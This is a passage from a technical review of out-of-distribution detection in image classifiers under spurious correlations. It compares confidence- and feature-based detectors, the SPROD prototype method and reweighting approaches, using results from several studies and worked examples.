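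For feature-based detection, they therefore add a training penalty that pushes the network towards feature vectors that carry no information about the background, even when the label is known. They apply the penalty to the reweighted data because water and waterbirds appear together so often in the original data that removing everything predictive of water would also remove much of what identifies a waterbird.

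All of this assumes that someone knows what the shortcut is. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) argues that robustness to spurious correlations requires additional knowledge, such as annotations of the shortcut. A rough substitute may be enough, such as the outer border of each image instead of a label for its background. But a hospital that hasn't noticed the metal token on its scans wouldn't know to annotate it.

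### The question is at fault

Li and colleagues reject the premise that a classifier trained only on known classes contains the information a detector needs. They first made this argument in a 2025 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*. In their view, training a network like the one that mistook dogs for trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes dogs. They don't claim that recognising unfamiliar inputs is inherently hard.

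On their account, neither uncertainty between known labels nor an unusual feature vector is the same thing as an input from a different distribution.

Even when the feature vector records the relevant difference, the developer may not know which entries the detector should use. Suppose an unfamiliar image differs from familiar ones by four standard deviations in a single entry, and all entries are independent and Gaussian. With two entries in total, a Mahalanobis detector that accepts 95% of familiar images flags about 96% of such unfamiliar ones. With 200 entries, it flags only about 20%, because ordinary variation in the other 199 obscures the difference. Using only the relevant entry would solve the problem, but which entry is relevant depends on the unknown class, of which the developer has no examples.

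Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to proposed remedies. Combining confidence with features fails when the features don't distinguish the input, since the network computes its confidence from those same features. Developers can also train the network on sample outliers, either to assign them low confidence or to put them in an added class for "anything else". This works best when later unknown inputs resemble the samples.

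Another remedy is to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which version of the model is right. It can be estimated, for example, by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks to zero as the amount of familiar data grows without limit. Inputs such as boats would still be OOD, so epistemic uncertainty cannot measure whether an input is OOD.

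Li and colleagues also do not accept generative models, which estimate how likely an input is under the training distribution, as a principled solution. Deciding whether an input is OOD requires comparing that likelihood with its likelihood under the OOD distribution, which $p(x)$ alone does not provide. In one of their examples, familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A correct model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, and its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left assigns lower likelihood to larger numbers across the range of the data, and its AUROC is 92%.

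This argument gives strong grounds for doubting that existing detectors are guaranteed to work, but weaker grounds for predicting that a particular network will fail, because the network may have learned a feature that its training task didn't require. Separating 1,000 kinds of object takes many more features than separating two, and some of those features will also distinguish unknown objects. Li and colleagues accept that training on more data and more classes generally helps, but they expect substantial errors to remain.

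### The target is at fault

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor exists to stop wrong predictions. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it labels correctly:

$$\mathcal D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

The function $\Omega$ gives the correct label. A perfect monitor would accept every input inside the scope and reject every input outside it, wherever it came from. Developers adopted OOD detection as a stand-in for this task because they believed that a model learns what its training data contain and nothing else.

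The belief can fail in both directions, as an invented stream of 1,000 images shows:

| | Images | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar birds | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Familiar kinds of bird in fog | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Boats | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A perfect detector of distribution shift flags the fog and the boats, so it catches 55 of the 100 errors but also rejects 45 correct answers. A perfect detector of new classes flags only the boats, so it rejects no correct answers but misses 60 errors.

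Guérin and colleagues add that "in-distribution" has no clear boundary. In one of their examples, a brightness factor of 2 lowers a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, and a factor of 4 lowers it to 37.9%. The definition of OOD doesn't determine which factor is large enough to count. It is usually much clearer whether an answer is wrong, and researchers can check this on any labelled test set.

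Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also conclude that a monitor should reject an input exactly when the classifier gets it wrong, that is, when $f(x)\neq y$. They use this rule to settle a dispute about covariate shift, such as photographs of birds in fog, which some researchers want to flag and others want to accept. Under the rule, both policies are wrong if the classifier gets some of these photographs right and others wrong. A monitor should therefore reject a photograph that a weak classifier gets wrong, but accept the same photograph for a robust classifier that gets it right.

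Later work on safety monitoring has adopted this target. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses it to study how to choose thresholds, and notes that the classifier usually gets even some training images wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the scope more loosely, as the inputs on which a model is "acceptably accurate", which also suits tasks where an answer can be nearly right.

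Anthony and Kamnitsas object to judging a monitor by whether it catches errors, since it then gets credit for accepting a diagnosis that is correct only because of an artefact. If the artefact later stops occurring with that diagnosis, the same reasoning will produce wrong answers. Shortcuts make correct answers of this kind especially likely, because a classifier that uses only the background still labels most waterbirds correctly. Counting errors won't reveal its dependence on the background until birds appear against unusual backgrounds.

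### Where the views are compatible

The arguments about the score and the classifier can both be true of the same network. Its output may depend almost entirely on the water while its feature vector still contains information about the boat's shape. In that case, a new score and retraining would both help. But Zhang and Ranganath propose retraining for feature-based detectors too, because they expect background information to make the distances less reliable. SPROD tries to address the same problem by using multiple averages, without changing the network.

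Anthony and Kamnitsas mostly discuss a different kind of shift from Li and colleagues. Anthony and Kamnitsas's ruler is a visible mark on a familiar kind of image, and early layers may register it without special training. Li and colleagues' dog, shown to a classifier of cars and trucks, is a new class, and recognising it may take features that the network never needed to learn. Li and colleagues do disagree with SPROD about unknown classes. SPROD assumes that a good set of existing features will usually separate unknown classes from known ones, and Li and colleagues deny that anyone can rely on this.

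Researchers can change the target while keeping any score or training method, since the target affects only how they judge the result. Guérin and colleagues point out that most existing detectors can serve as error monitors without modification. Averly and Chao suggest combining MSP with other scores, much as Anthony and Kamnitsas do. Detecting shift and detecting errors are the same task when every input is either from a new class or a familiar image that the classifier labels correctly. The tasks differ once the classifier mislabels familiar images or labels changed ones correctly.

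The table below compares the predictions. "Without labels" means without knowing the correct answers for the new inputs. Not every researcher addressed every question, so entries marked "implied" follow from their arguments rather than explicit claims.

| What is at fault | Do features reveal the shift? | Does training restore detection? | Does a detected shift mean an error? | Can errors be found without labels? |
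|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score | Yes, often when confidence does not | Retraining is unnecessary if the features are good | Not reliably, since unusual images can still get correct answers | Partly, by combining confidence with features |
| The classifier | Poorly, while the features also encode the shortcut | Yes, if developers know the shortcut | Yes for new classes, the only shift considered | Yes for new classes, after retraining (implied) |
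| The question | Not reliably, since the network may not have learned the difference | No, if it only separates known classes; more varied data helps somewhat | Yes for new classes; under covariate shift the model should generalise | Not reliably, since errors on new classes can be confident (implied) |
| The target | Perhaps, but this is the wrong test of a monitor | A more accurate classifier usually makes errors easier to detect | Only for new classes | Often, using existing scores, though measuring success requires labels |

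## Do the model's features reveal what its confidence hides?

Feature-based detectors can catch some of the unfamiliar images that a network classifies confidently. In experiments, they often work when the whole scene is unfamiliar, but they work much less well when an unfamiliar object appears in a familiar setting, which is also when a shortcut is most likely to raise the network's confidence.

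### Five scores on the same networks

Ming and colleagues compared five scores on their three datasets, using networks trained with a strong shortcut. MSP, the energy score and ODIN are confidence-based. ODIN refines MSP by rescaling the logits and slightly altering each image before measuring confidence. The Mahalanobis distance and the Gram score are feature-based. The Gram score uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features respond together, and flags an image when these values differ from those found in training.

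| FPR95 (%) | Waterbirds, spurious | Waterbirds, non-spurious | CelebA, spurious | CelebA, non-spurious | ColorMNIST, spurious | ColorMNIST, non-spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.7 | 47.5 | 83.7 | 22.6 | 43.0 | 3.2 |
| ODIN | 77.3 | 34.1 | 81.1 | 11.5 | 38.1 | 1.9 |
| Energy | 74.2 | 37.4 | 71.3 | 13.9 | 30.5 | 7.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4 | 0.8 | 78.8 | 2.3 | 15.0 | <0.1 |
| Gram | 58.3 | 0.7 | 81.2 | 3.1 | 4.3 | <0.1 |

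On Waterbirds, the confidence-based detector MSP accepted 47.53% of the non-spurious images, while the feature-based detector Mahalanobis accepted 0.80%. The networks' features therefore contained clear signs that these images were unusual, even when confidence was high.

Switching from MSP to Mahalanobis lowered FPR95 only from 74.68% to 69.35% on birdless scenes of water and land. Ming and colleagues don't report how much these results varied between runs, but the energy score's FPR95 had a standard deviation of 13 points over four runs in the same setting. The five-point improvement is small compared with that, although some of the variation may cancel out when both scores come from the same networks.

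Results on the other datasets were mixed. Features helped a lot with unknown digits on familiar colours, where FPR95 fell from 43% with MSP to 15% with Mahalanobis and 4% with Gram. This may be an easy case, because a ColorMNIST image contains little besides a colour and the shape of a digit. On CelebA, the energy score accepted fewer bald men than either feature-based score did, although Mahalanobis had a slightly higher AUROC (83.1% against 82.0%). Ming and colleagues say Mahalanobis helps most with spurious inputs, but in their own results Gram did better than Mahalanobis on two of the three datasets.

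They also plotted the CelebA feature vectors. Images of house numbers formed a separate group, far from the familiar faces. Images of bald men lay between the clusters for grey hair and other hair colours, and some overlapped with the familiar images.

The choice of test images may explain part of the near-perfect result on non-spurious inputs. On Waterbirds, the training backgrounds and the spurious scenes both come from Places, while the non-spurious images come from other collections, which may differ in resolution, compression or colour. A detector that responded to these differences could flag a landscape from another collection without detecting anything unusual in its content. The same differences would not help it flag a boat photographed by the same camera as the gulls.

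### Why a second study found less benefit

Zhang and Ranganath also tested Mahalanobis distance. On Waterbirds, it could do worse than confidence-based detection even when the shortcut was strong. Its AUROC on spurious inputs was poor and stayed fairly stable as the correlation grew.

They computed the distance from the feature vector alone, which comes from the last layer before the output. They say that Ming and colleagues combined features from all layers. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures. Later layers may discard some of this information, so a detector that uses every layer has more chances to find something unusual.

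However, deciding how much each layer should count typically requires a validation set of OOD images. Tuning on these images gives the detector an advantage if they resemble the test images. A factory can't tune its detector this way if no one knows what the next defect will look like.

Zhang and Ranganath also point to the random seed behind their version of Waterbirds and to their different CelebA task. Neither study changed the layers while keeping everything else fixed, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

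On the spurious Waterbirds images, Ming and colleagues measured an AUROC of 82.7% for Mahalanobis and 81.0% for the energy score. A small change in the set-up could reverse that order, so there may not be much of a difference to explain. Both studies found that feature-based detection does worse on spurious inputs than on non-spurious ones.

### Features the network never learned

Li and colleagues object to feature-based detectors because the network may never have learned the distinguishing feature, or the detector may give it too little weight. They ran experiments on both objections.

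To illustrate the first, they trained a ResNet-18 to sort small photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs, for which it had no label. In a two-dimensional projection of the feature vectors, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. This is because fur or a face is enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network could do well without learning how cats differ from dogs.

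This experiment doesn't prove that the necessary features were missing. The AUROC would also be low if the vectors contained the difference but the distance formula gave it too little weight. A projection onto two dimensions also discards most of what a vector contains.

Li and colleagues tested the possibility more directly on two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs, a newer type of image network), all trained on ImageNet-1K. They used ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the OOD images. For each combination of network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier on feature vectors labelled as familiar or OOD. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from examples of the OOD images, which a real detector would have to catch without having seen any. If the oracle can't separate familiar images from OOD images when tested on images it wasn't trained on, a detector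 that lacks those examples is unlikely to do better.

Even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder OOD sets. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible and conclude that no feature-based detector can catch these images.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear and can miss differences that a distance would detect. Suppose a feature vector has one entry. Two known classes centre on −5 and 5, an unknown class centres on 0, and all have a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier can only rank the inputs from left to right, which gives an AUROC of 50%. Ranking them by distance to the nearest known centre gives over 99%. The bald men in the CelebA plot resemble this case, because they lay between two known clusters. With hundreds of entries, though, a linear classifier has many more ways to separate two groups, so the oracle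 is probably more reliable on ImageNet than in this example.

### Relevant directions among irrelevant ones

The oracle did better than Mahalanobis distance on the same feature vectors, so the features contained useful information that Mahalanobis distance didn't use. Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to irrelevant directions in the feature space, where ordinary variation obscures the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

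They measured the effect with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They applied PCA to the familiar and OOD vectors together, recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, and chose whichever number gave the highest AUROC. On average, this raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points. For the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis and the oracle, so the main problem in those networks was how the detector used the features rather than what the network had learned.

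No one could apply this method in practice, because Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose both the directions and their number. With the smaller ViT, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD also made detection significantly worse for two other kinds of OOD image, Textures and iNaturalist. Tuning a detector on one kind of unfamiliar image might therefore weaken it against another.

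Some detectors try to discount irrelevant variation using only familiar data. Relative Mahalanobis compares an input's distance to each class with its distance to the training data as a whole. ViM adds an extra logit based on the feature vector's distance from the main directions of the training data. Li and colleagues found that neither consistently solved the problem on ImageNet-OOD. Both improved on ordinary Mahalanobis for the ResNets, but for the ViTs they performed about the same or worse.

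Combining confidence and features was no more dependable. Li and colleagues added a normalised MSP score to a normalised Mahalanobis score, which should help if the two fail on different inputs. The sum improved detection on Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Another of their experiments suggests that the distance formula may be part of the problem. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which familiar images vary little. Li and colleagues gradually removed this weighting for a ResNet-50 by moving the covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. The fit to familiar images got worse at each step, while detection of ImageNet-OOD got better, much as in their example with two Gaussians. This suggests that, for these images, Mahalanobis distance gave too little weight to some directions in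 which familiar images vary a lot.

None of these experiments used a planted shortcut, so they don't measure how much a familiar background adds to the difficulty.

### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

The weight given to each direction may also help explain an unexpected result about colour. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks. Most detectors did better on an unfamiliar mark when its colour resembled the region of interest, the part of the image that the classifier relies on. The effect's name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

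Their largest tests used photographs of skin lesions. They trained networks to tell malignant from benign lesions on images without rulers, ink or colour charts, then tested detectors on images that contained ink or a chart. The lesions are reddish brown on average, and with Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

Feature-based detectors were more sensitive to colour than confidence-based ones. Across the tests with real ink and real charts, AUROC was lower for colours unlike the lesion, by an average of 7.1 percentage points with feature-based detectors and 1.5 points with confidence-based ones. However, Anthony and colleagues define these groups differently from the other studies. They count detectors that use the last layer before the output as confidence-based, which would include the Mahalanobis score that Zhang and Ranganath tested.

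Sensitivity to colour did not always make feature-based detectors worse than confidence-based ones. The table below gives each group's average AUROC for marks in colours unlike the lesion's.

| Average AUROC, colours unlike the lesion (%) | Ink | Colour charts |
|---|---|---|
| 17 feature-based detectors | 63 | 80 |
| 13 confidence-based detectors | 71 | 60 |

Detectors that use the model's features thus did better than those that use its confidence on the charts but worse on the ink, even though charts and ink are both foreign marks on the same kind of photograph. These figures are probably optimistic for both groups, because Anthony and colleagues report each detector with its best-performing settings.

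The images with red marks might have differed from the others in some way besides colour. To check, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts while preserving their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors again did better on the lesion-coloured charts, so colour itself seems to matter.

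An experiment on chest X-rays provides stronger evidence about the role of the region of interest. The networks learned to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area, and the unfamiliar mark was a square covering 1% of the image. Mahalanobis detection was better for bright squares than for dark ones, with AUROC falling by an average of 6.31% from the brightest to the darkest. Anthony and colleagues then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks. Detection was now better for dark squares, with AUROC falling by 4.28% from the darkest to the brightest. Because the squares were the same in both cases, their brightness alone can't explain the result.

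Tests on photographs of industrial parts gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training vectors had an AUROC of 71% for metal nuts marked with ink of a similar colour and 37% for nuts marked with ink of other colours. The second figure is below chance, so the detector tended to rank those marked nuts as more familiar than the clean ones. These results come from only 16 marked nuts in total.

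The effect also depends on the layer. In a ResNet-18 trained on the lesions, the Mahalanobis detector caught red ink better than purple or black at most layers, but the advantage disappeared or reversed at some. Anthony and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the best layer for detecting one kind of mark was the worst for another. Someone who tuned a detector on rulers could therefore choose a layer that misses ink. The choice of layers is also a plausible reason why Ming and colleagues disagree with Zhang and Ranganath.

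### Why a similar colour can be easier to detect

Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour differences lie mostly along directions in which the training vectors already vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight, so a mark of an unusual colour could change the vector considerably and still leave its score ordinary.

Anthony and colleagues tested this on an early layer of a ResNet-18. For each principal direction, they measured how well it separated marks that matched the lesion's colour from marks that did not, and compared this with how much the training vectors varied along it. The two were moderately correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean that they always rose together. They therefore say only that this may explain the large drops for feature-based detectors.

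The correlation leaves part of the effect unexplained. If black ink differed from red only by an extra shift along a direction with little weight, black ink would be slightly easier to detect, because any extra shift increases the distance. For red ink to be easier to detect, it must also cause a larger shift in directions with more weight. That could happen if a network trained to examine reddish regions responds more strongly to a reddish mark than to a black one, but the correlation doesn't test this.

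Anthony and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect. They used the colour charts to find the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours, then removed those directions before testing on ink. This narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors. Unlike the directions that Li and colleagues selected, these carried over from one test to another, probably because charts and ink both differ from the lesion in colour. A developer would still have to know in advance that colour was the problem. Randomly varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, narrowing the gap for some detectors and widening it for others. Strong variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

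The effect seems at first to contradict the view that familiar features hide an unfamiliar input. Detectors miss a boat on water because the water resembles the training images, but they detect red ink more easily even though it resembles a lesion.

The studies make different comparisons, however. Ming and colleagues compare an unfamiliar background with one that was present throughout training, and the familiar background moves the feature vector towards those of the training images. Anthony and colleagues compare two marks that are absent from training, each on an image that still contains a lesion. A red mark adds a second lesion-coloured region, which may push the network's responses beyond their usual range. The red mark looks more like a lesion to a person than black ink does, but a detector measures how far the whole image's feature vector has moved.

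The training images contained no ink, so its colour could not have predicted the diagnosis, and the ink was not a shortcut in the way water is. If red ink had accompanied malignant lesions in training, the network could have learned to treat it as evidence of malignancy, and a red mark would then have made a feature vector more typical of that class. Anthony and colleagues limit their claim to marks that are hard to detect, and their results don't show that a familiar shortcut makes an unknown class easier to detect.

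### SPROD step by step

SPROD, the detector from *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives each class several averages. It takes feature vectors from a network already trained on other images, scales each vector to length 1 so that only its direction matters, and then works in three stages.

1. It computes the average vector of each class, called a prototype.
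2. It assigns every training image to the class with the nearest prototype. Within each class, it computes one average for the images that it classified correctly and another for each wrong class to which it assigned some of the others. With two classes, this gives up to four prototypes.
3. It reassigns each image to the nearest prototype of its own class and recomputes the averages. This corrects the groups from the second stage, where some waterbirds on land may have remained with those on water because the first prototypes happened to classify them correctly.

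A new image's score is its ordinary (Euclidean) distance to the nearest prototype.

A simplified example shows how this helps. Each vector has two entries and is not scaled to length 1. The first entry is 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for a boat. The second is 2 for a water background and −2 for a land background. If 90% of each type of bird appears on its usual background, the first-stage prototypes are (1, 1.6) for waterbirds and (−1, −1.6) for landbirds.

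| | Vector | Distance to nearest prototype, stage 1 | Distance to nearest prototype, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | 2.04 | 0 |
| Boat on water | (0, 2) | 1.08 | 1.00 |

After the first stage, the boat is closer to a prototype than the waterbird on land is. Birds on unusual backgrounds make up 10% of the familiar images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images has to accept some of these birds, and it then accepts the boat too. The second stage finds these birds because the waterbird on land is closer to the landbird prototype than to its own. Once they have their own prototypes, the boat is the farthest of the three from any prototype. The boat has barely moved, but detection improves because the developer no longer needs a loose threshold to accept birds on unusual backgrounds.

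SPROD's developers compared it with 11 other detectors, including MSP, the energy score, Mahalanobis and ViM. They used five sets of images with shortcuts, among them Waterbirds, CelebA and a new collection of animals in varied settings, and focused on the strongest correlation in each. On average, SPROD improved AUROC by 4.7% and FPR95 by 9.3% over the second-best detector. The developers also reported near-perfect detection of non-spurious inputs. These are their own tests, and SPROD may not be the best choice for a particular set of images even though it did best on average.

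The second stage assumes that a misclassified training image shares a shortcut with the class SPROD wrongly assigned it to. This is plausible for a waterbird on land, but SPROD can also misclassify an image because it is blurred or has the wrong label. The refinement also needs training images that lack their class's usual shortcut. If every waterbird in training appeared on water, SPROD would have no images from which to build a prototype for waterbirds on land, and a real one might trigger a false alarm.

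SPROD depends most heavily on the network that supplies the features. By default, it uses this network without further training on the new task, so the features needn't be limited to what separates two kinds of bird. A network trained on many kinds of object has probably learned something about boats. This partly avoids the problem that Li and colleagues illustrated with dogs, but only if the earlier training covered the relevant differences.

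Because SPROD uses ordinary distance, it also doesn't reduce the weight of directions in which familiar images vary a lot, which may be an advantage given the ResNet-50 result on ImageNet-OOD. But it doesn't select the relevant directions either, so variation in irrelevant ones can still obscure a small difference. In the example, SPROD can detect the boat only because the boat's first entry is 0. If the network gave it a 1, as it does for waterbirds, the boat would lie exactly on the prototype for waterbirds on water, and SPROD would accept it.

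## Can different training restore detection?

SPROD leaves the network unchanged, but different training could give the network better features or make its predictions depend less on the background. Zhang and Ranganath tried this on Waterbirds and raised the energy score's AUROC on birdless scenes from 82% to 87%, but they had to know that the background was the shortcut. Li and colleagues examined methods that don't require this knowledge, such as training on outliers, combining several networks and using much larger models. Some of these improve detection, but none makes it reliable.

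### Weighting birds on unusual backgrounds

Zhang and Ranganath give each training example the weight $p(y)/p(y\mid z_e)$, where $z_e$ is the shortcut, here the background. Suppose a set of photographs has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with $r=0.9$, so that waterbirds make up 90% of the birds on water and 10% of those on land. A waterbird on water then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

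| | Images | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |

All four groups now count equally. A classifier that used only the background could lower its loss from 0.69 to 0.33 on the original images, but it can't get below 0.69 on the weighted images, because each background appears equally often with each type of bird. In the Gaussian model of Ming and colleagues, the shortcut term $2\beta s$ drops out of the best classifier, and a boat on a lake gets a probability of 50%.

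The 100 birds on unusual backgrounds now have half of the total weight, which makes training noisier. Averages over the weighted set vary about as much as averages over 360 equally weighted photographs, or only 190 at $r=0.95$. A simpler option is to discard images until the groups are equal, which would leave 200 photographs in this example. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath found that discarding images worked about as well as weighting for confidence-based detection, but gave worse feature-based detection and lower accuracy.

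The weights may also lose their effect late in training. Ordinary gradient training tends towards the max-margin solution, which gives every training example a margin of at least 1 regardless of its weight, so a network trained for long enough could return to the shortcut. Zhang and Ranganath reduce this risk by keeping the version of the network with the lowest weighted loss on validation images.

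The weights come from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, which also gives a condition under which they work. If the background adds no information about the label beyond what the classifier's features provide, the classifier does at least as well as one that ignores the image, however birds and backgrounds are paired. The condition can fail when each input mixes label and shortcut. Suppose the network sees only $y-z_e$ and $y+z_e$, both with added noise. Adding the two equally would cancel the shortcut, but if the second is less noisy, the best predictor on the weighted data relies on it more, and part of the shortcut remains. Photographs should be easier because the background is directly visible. The guarantee covers only known birds on new backgrounds, so experiments are needed to show whether the method helps detect boats.

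### Removing the background from the features

For feature-based detectors, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty to the weighted loss. A second network, called a critic, tries to guess the background from the feature vector $z(x)$ and the label. The penalty measures how much better the critic does than someone who knows only how common each background is:

$$\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{q(z_e\mid z(x),y)}{p(z_e)}\right]$$

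Here $q$ is the critic's probability for the true background. If the two backgrounds are equally common and the critic always gives the true one 90%, the penalty is $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.59. If the critic can do no better than 50%, the penalty is zero. The critic needs further training after every update to the main network, which takes a lot of computation, but the finished classifier runs as fast as any other.

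The critic needs the label to detect some features that depend on the shortcut. Zhang and Ranganath give an example in which each input consists of a core value and a shortcut value, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. A network could add the two and subtract 1 whenever the total exceeds 1. The result is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every value of the shortcut, so a critic given only this result could learn nothing about the shortcut. A critic also given the core value could work out the shortcut exactly, so the penalty would discourage this feature. This matters for detection when unfamiliar inputs have core values between −1 and 0, because adding the shortcut puts half of them between 0 and 1, among the familiar inputs. If the network passed on the core value alone, every unfamiliar input would be negative and easy to detect.

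### Results by dataset and score

Zhang and Ranganath tested both methods in two settings, where the shortcut matched the label in 70% or 90% of training images. In their version of ColorMNIST, the digit matches the label only 75% of the time.

| Spurious OOD inputs | Confidence-based scores, with weights | Mahalanobis, with weights and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Better | Better |
| CelebA | Better | Better at 70%; results at 90% varied too much to tell |
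| ColorMNIST | Better, except with the energy score | No reliable gain |

For the energy score on Waterbirds at 70%, AUROC rose from 82.1% to 86.9% over four runs. The gain is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The same pattern appeared in versions of Waterbirds generated with three more random seeds.

Mahalanobis is probably an exception on ColorMNIST because the digit often doesn't match the label, so each class contains many zeros and many ones. Mahalanobis distance fits a single average to both groups, which lies between them, where there are few images. Removing colour from the features makes this fit worse.

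The weights also changed how well the classifiers recognised known classes on test sets where shortcut and label were unrelated.

| Accuracy after training at 90% (%) | Ordinary training | Weights | Weights and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 48.9 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| Waterbirds | 89.4 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| CelebA | 84.7 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

With ordinary training, the ColorMNIST classifiers did no better than guessing, as expected if they used only colour. When trained with the weights, they reached about the best accuracy possible from the digit. Zhang and Ranganath take results like these as evidence that a classifier more robust to the shortcut also detects unfamiliar inputs better. But detection can improve without higher accuracy, as on Waterbirds at 70%, where the energy score's AUROC rose by almost five points while accuracy stayed at about 93%.

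The weights also improved detection of images that lack the shortcut. On Waterbirds at 90%, MSP's AUROC for house numbers rose from 91.5% to 96.3%, while at 70% it stayed at 97%. This fits the earlier suggestion that a classifier that relies heavily on backgrounds responds to colours and textures found in almost any picture.

However, the same network may not suit both kinds of detector. With the weights and penalty together, MSP's AUROC for house numbers fell to 69.8%, although Mahalanobis separated them perfectly. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the fall to difficulties in training with the penalty. The penalty also left some background information in the features. A separate model that predicted the background from the feature vectors had an AUROC of 93.5% after ordinary training, 92.7% with the weights and 74.5% with both. The weights left nearly all of the background information in the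 features, even though they changed how the classifier used it.

### Why training on several environments did not help

Ming and colleagues had already tried five methods that use information about the background. These come from domain generalisation, which trains a classifier on data from several environments so that it will work in new ones.

| Training method | What it encourages | Waterbirds FPR95 (%) | CelebA FPR95 (%) |
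|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Low average loss | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | One final layer that is best in every environment | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | Low loss in the worst group | 70.8 | 68.8 |
| Risk extrapolation (REx) | Similar loss in every environment | 73.8 | 72.4 |
| DANN | Features that don't reveal the environment | 72.8 | 70.0 |
| CDANN | The same, within each class | 72.4 | 69.9 |

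Group DRO did best on both datasets, but its gains over ordinary training were smaller than the standard deviations. It lowered FPR95 by 3.4 points on Waterbirds, where the standard deviation was about 12 points over four runs, and by 2.5 points on CelebA, where the standard deviation was more than 4 points.

Part of the explanation is the result behind the earlier example of the two nature reserves, where a classifier used the background and was still optimal at both. Ming and colleagues state it as Lemma 2. Let one background feature measure open water and another measure reeds, each with variance 1. At the first reserve, waterbirds average 2 for open water and 0 for reeds. At the second, they average 0 and 4. Landbirds have the opposite values. The lemma looks for a direction $p$ in which the background is equally informative at both reserves:

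$$\frac{p^\top\mu_1}{v_1}=\frac{p^\top\mu_2}{v_2}=\beta$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the waterbirds' averages at the two reserves, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their variances. Giving open water twice the weight of reeds solves this, because $2\times2+1\times0$ equals $2\times0+1\times4$. Scaled to length 1, this direction gives $\beta\approx1.79$ at both reserves. Comparing the reserves therefore can't reveal that the classifier uses the background. A third reserve where landbirds lived on the water would reveal this reliance, since no positive $\beta$ would then work at all three. But with enough other background features, some combination could again fit all three reserves.

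Zhang and Ranganath point to how the tests were set up. They say each environment had a single background, water in one and land in the other. If the classes were equally common, a classifier that looked only at the background could assign waterbird a probability of 70% over water and 30% over land. Those probabilities are correct in each environment for a classifier that knows nothing else, so it meets IRM's requirement without using the bird. For IRM to work, every environment would have to include the same backgrounds, with different proportions of waterbirds.

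Group DRO should discourage the shortcut if the groups combine bird and background, because a classifier that relies on water does badly on waterbirds on land. Ming and colleagues define the groups this way. Zhang and Ranganath note that the software they used requires every class to appear in every environment, which would mean that the background alone defines the groups. This might explain why the gain was so small.

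Their result of 86.9% on Waterbirds is higher than group DRO's 82.9%, but the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and the two studies generated their datasets separately. The evidence that the weights beat ordinary training is stronger.

### Finding the shortcut without labels

The main drawback of the weights is that someone must identify the shortcut and either record it for each training image or find a stand-in. For Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath trained a network to predict the type of bird from the outer border of each photograph and used its probabilities as $p(y\mid z_e)$. Detection and accuracy were about as good as with the true background labels, but the method works only if the bird is in the middle and the shortcut is not. For pneumonia, *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* used the parts of an X-ray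 outside the lungs. *Nuisances via Negativa* instead corrupts the core feature in the training data, so that a model trained on the result mostly learns whatever shortcuts remain. The developer then needs to know what makes the label true, rather than what the shortcut is.

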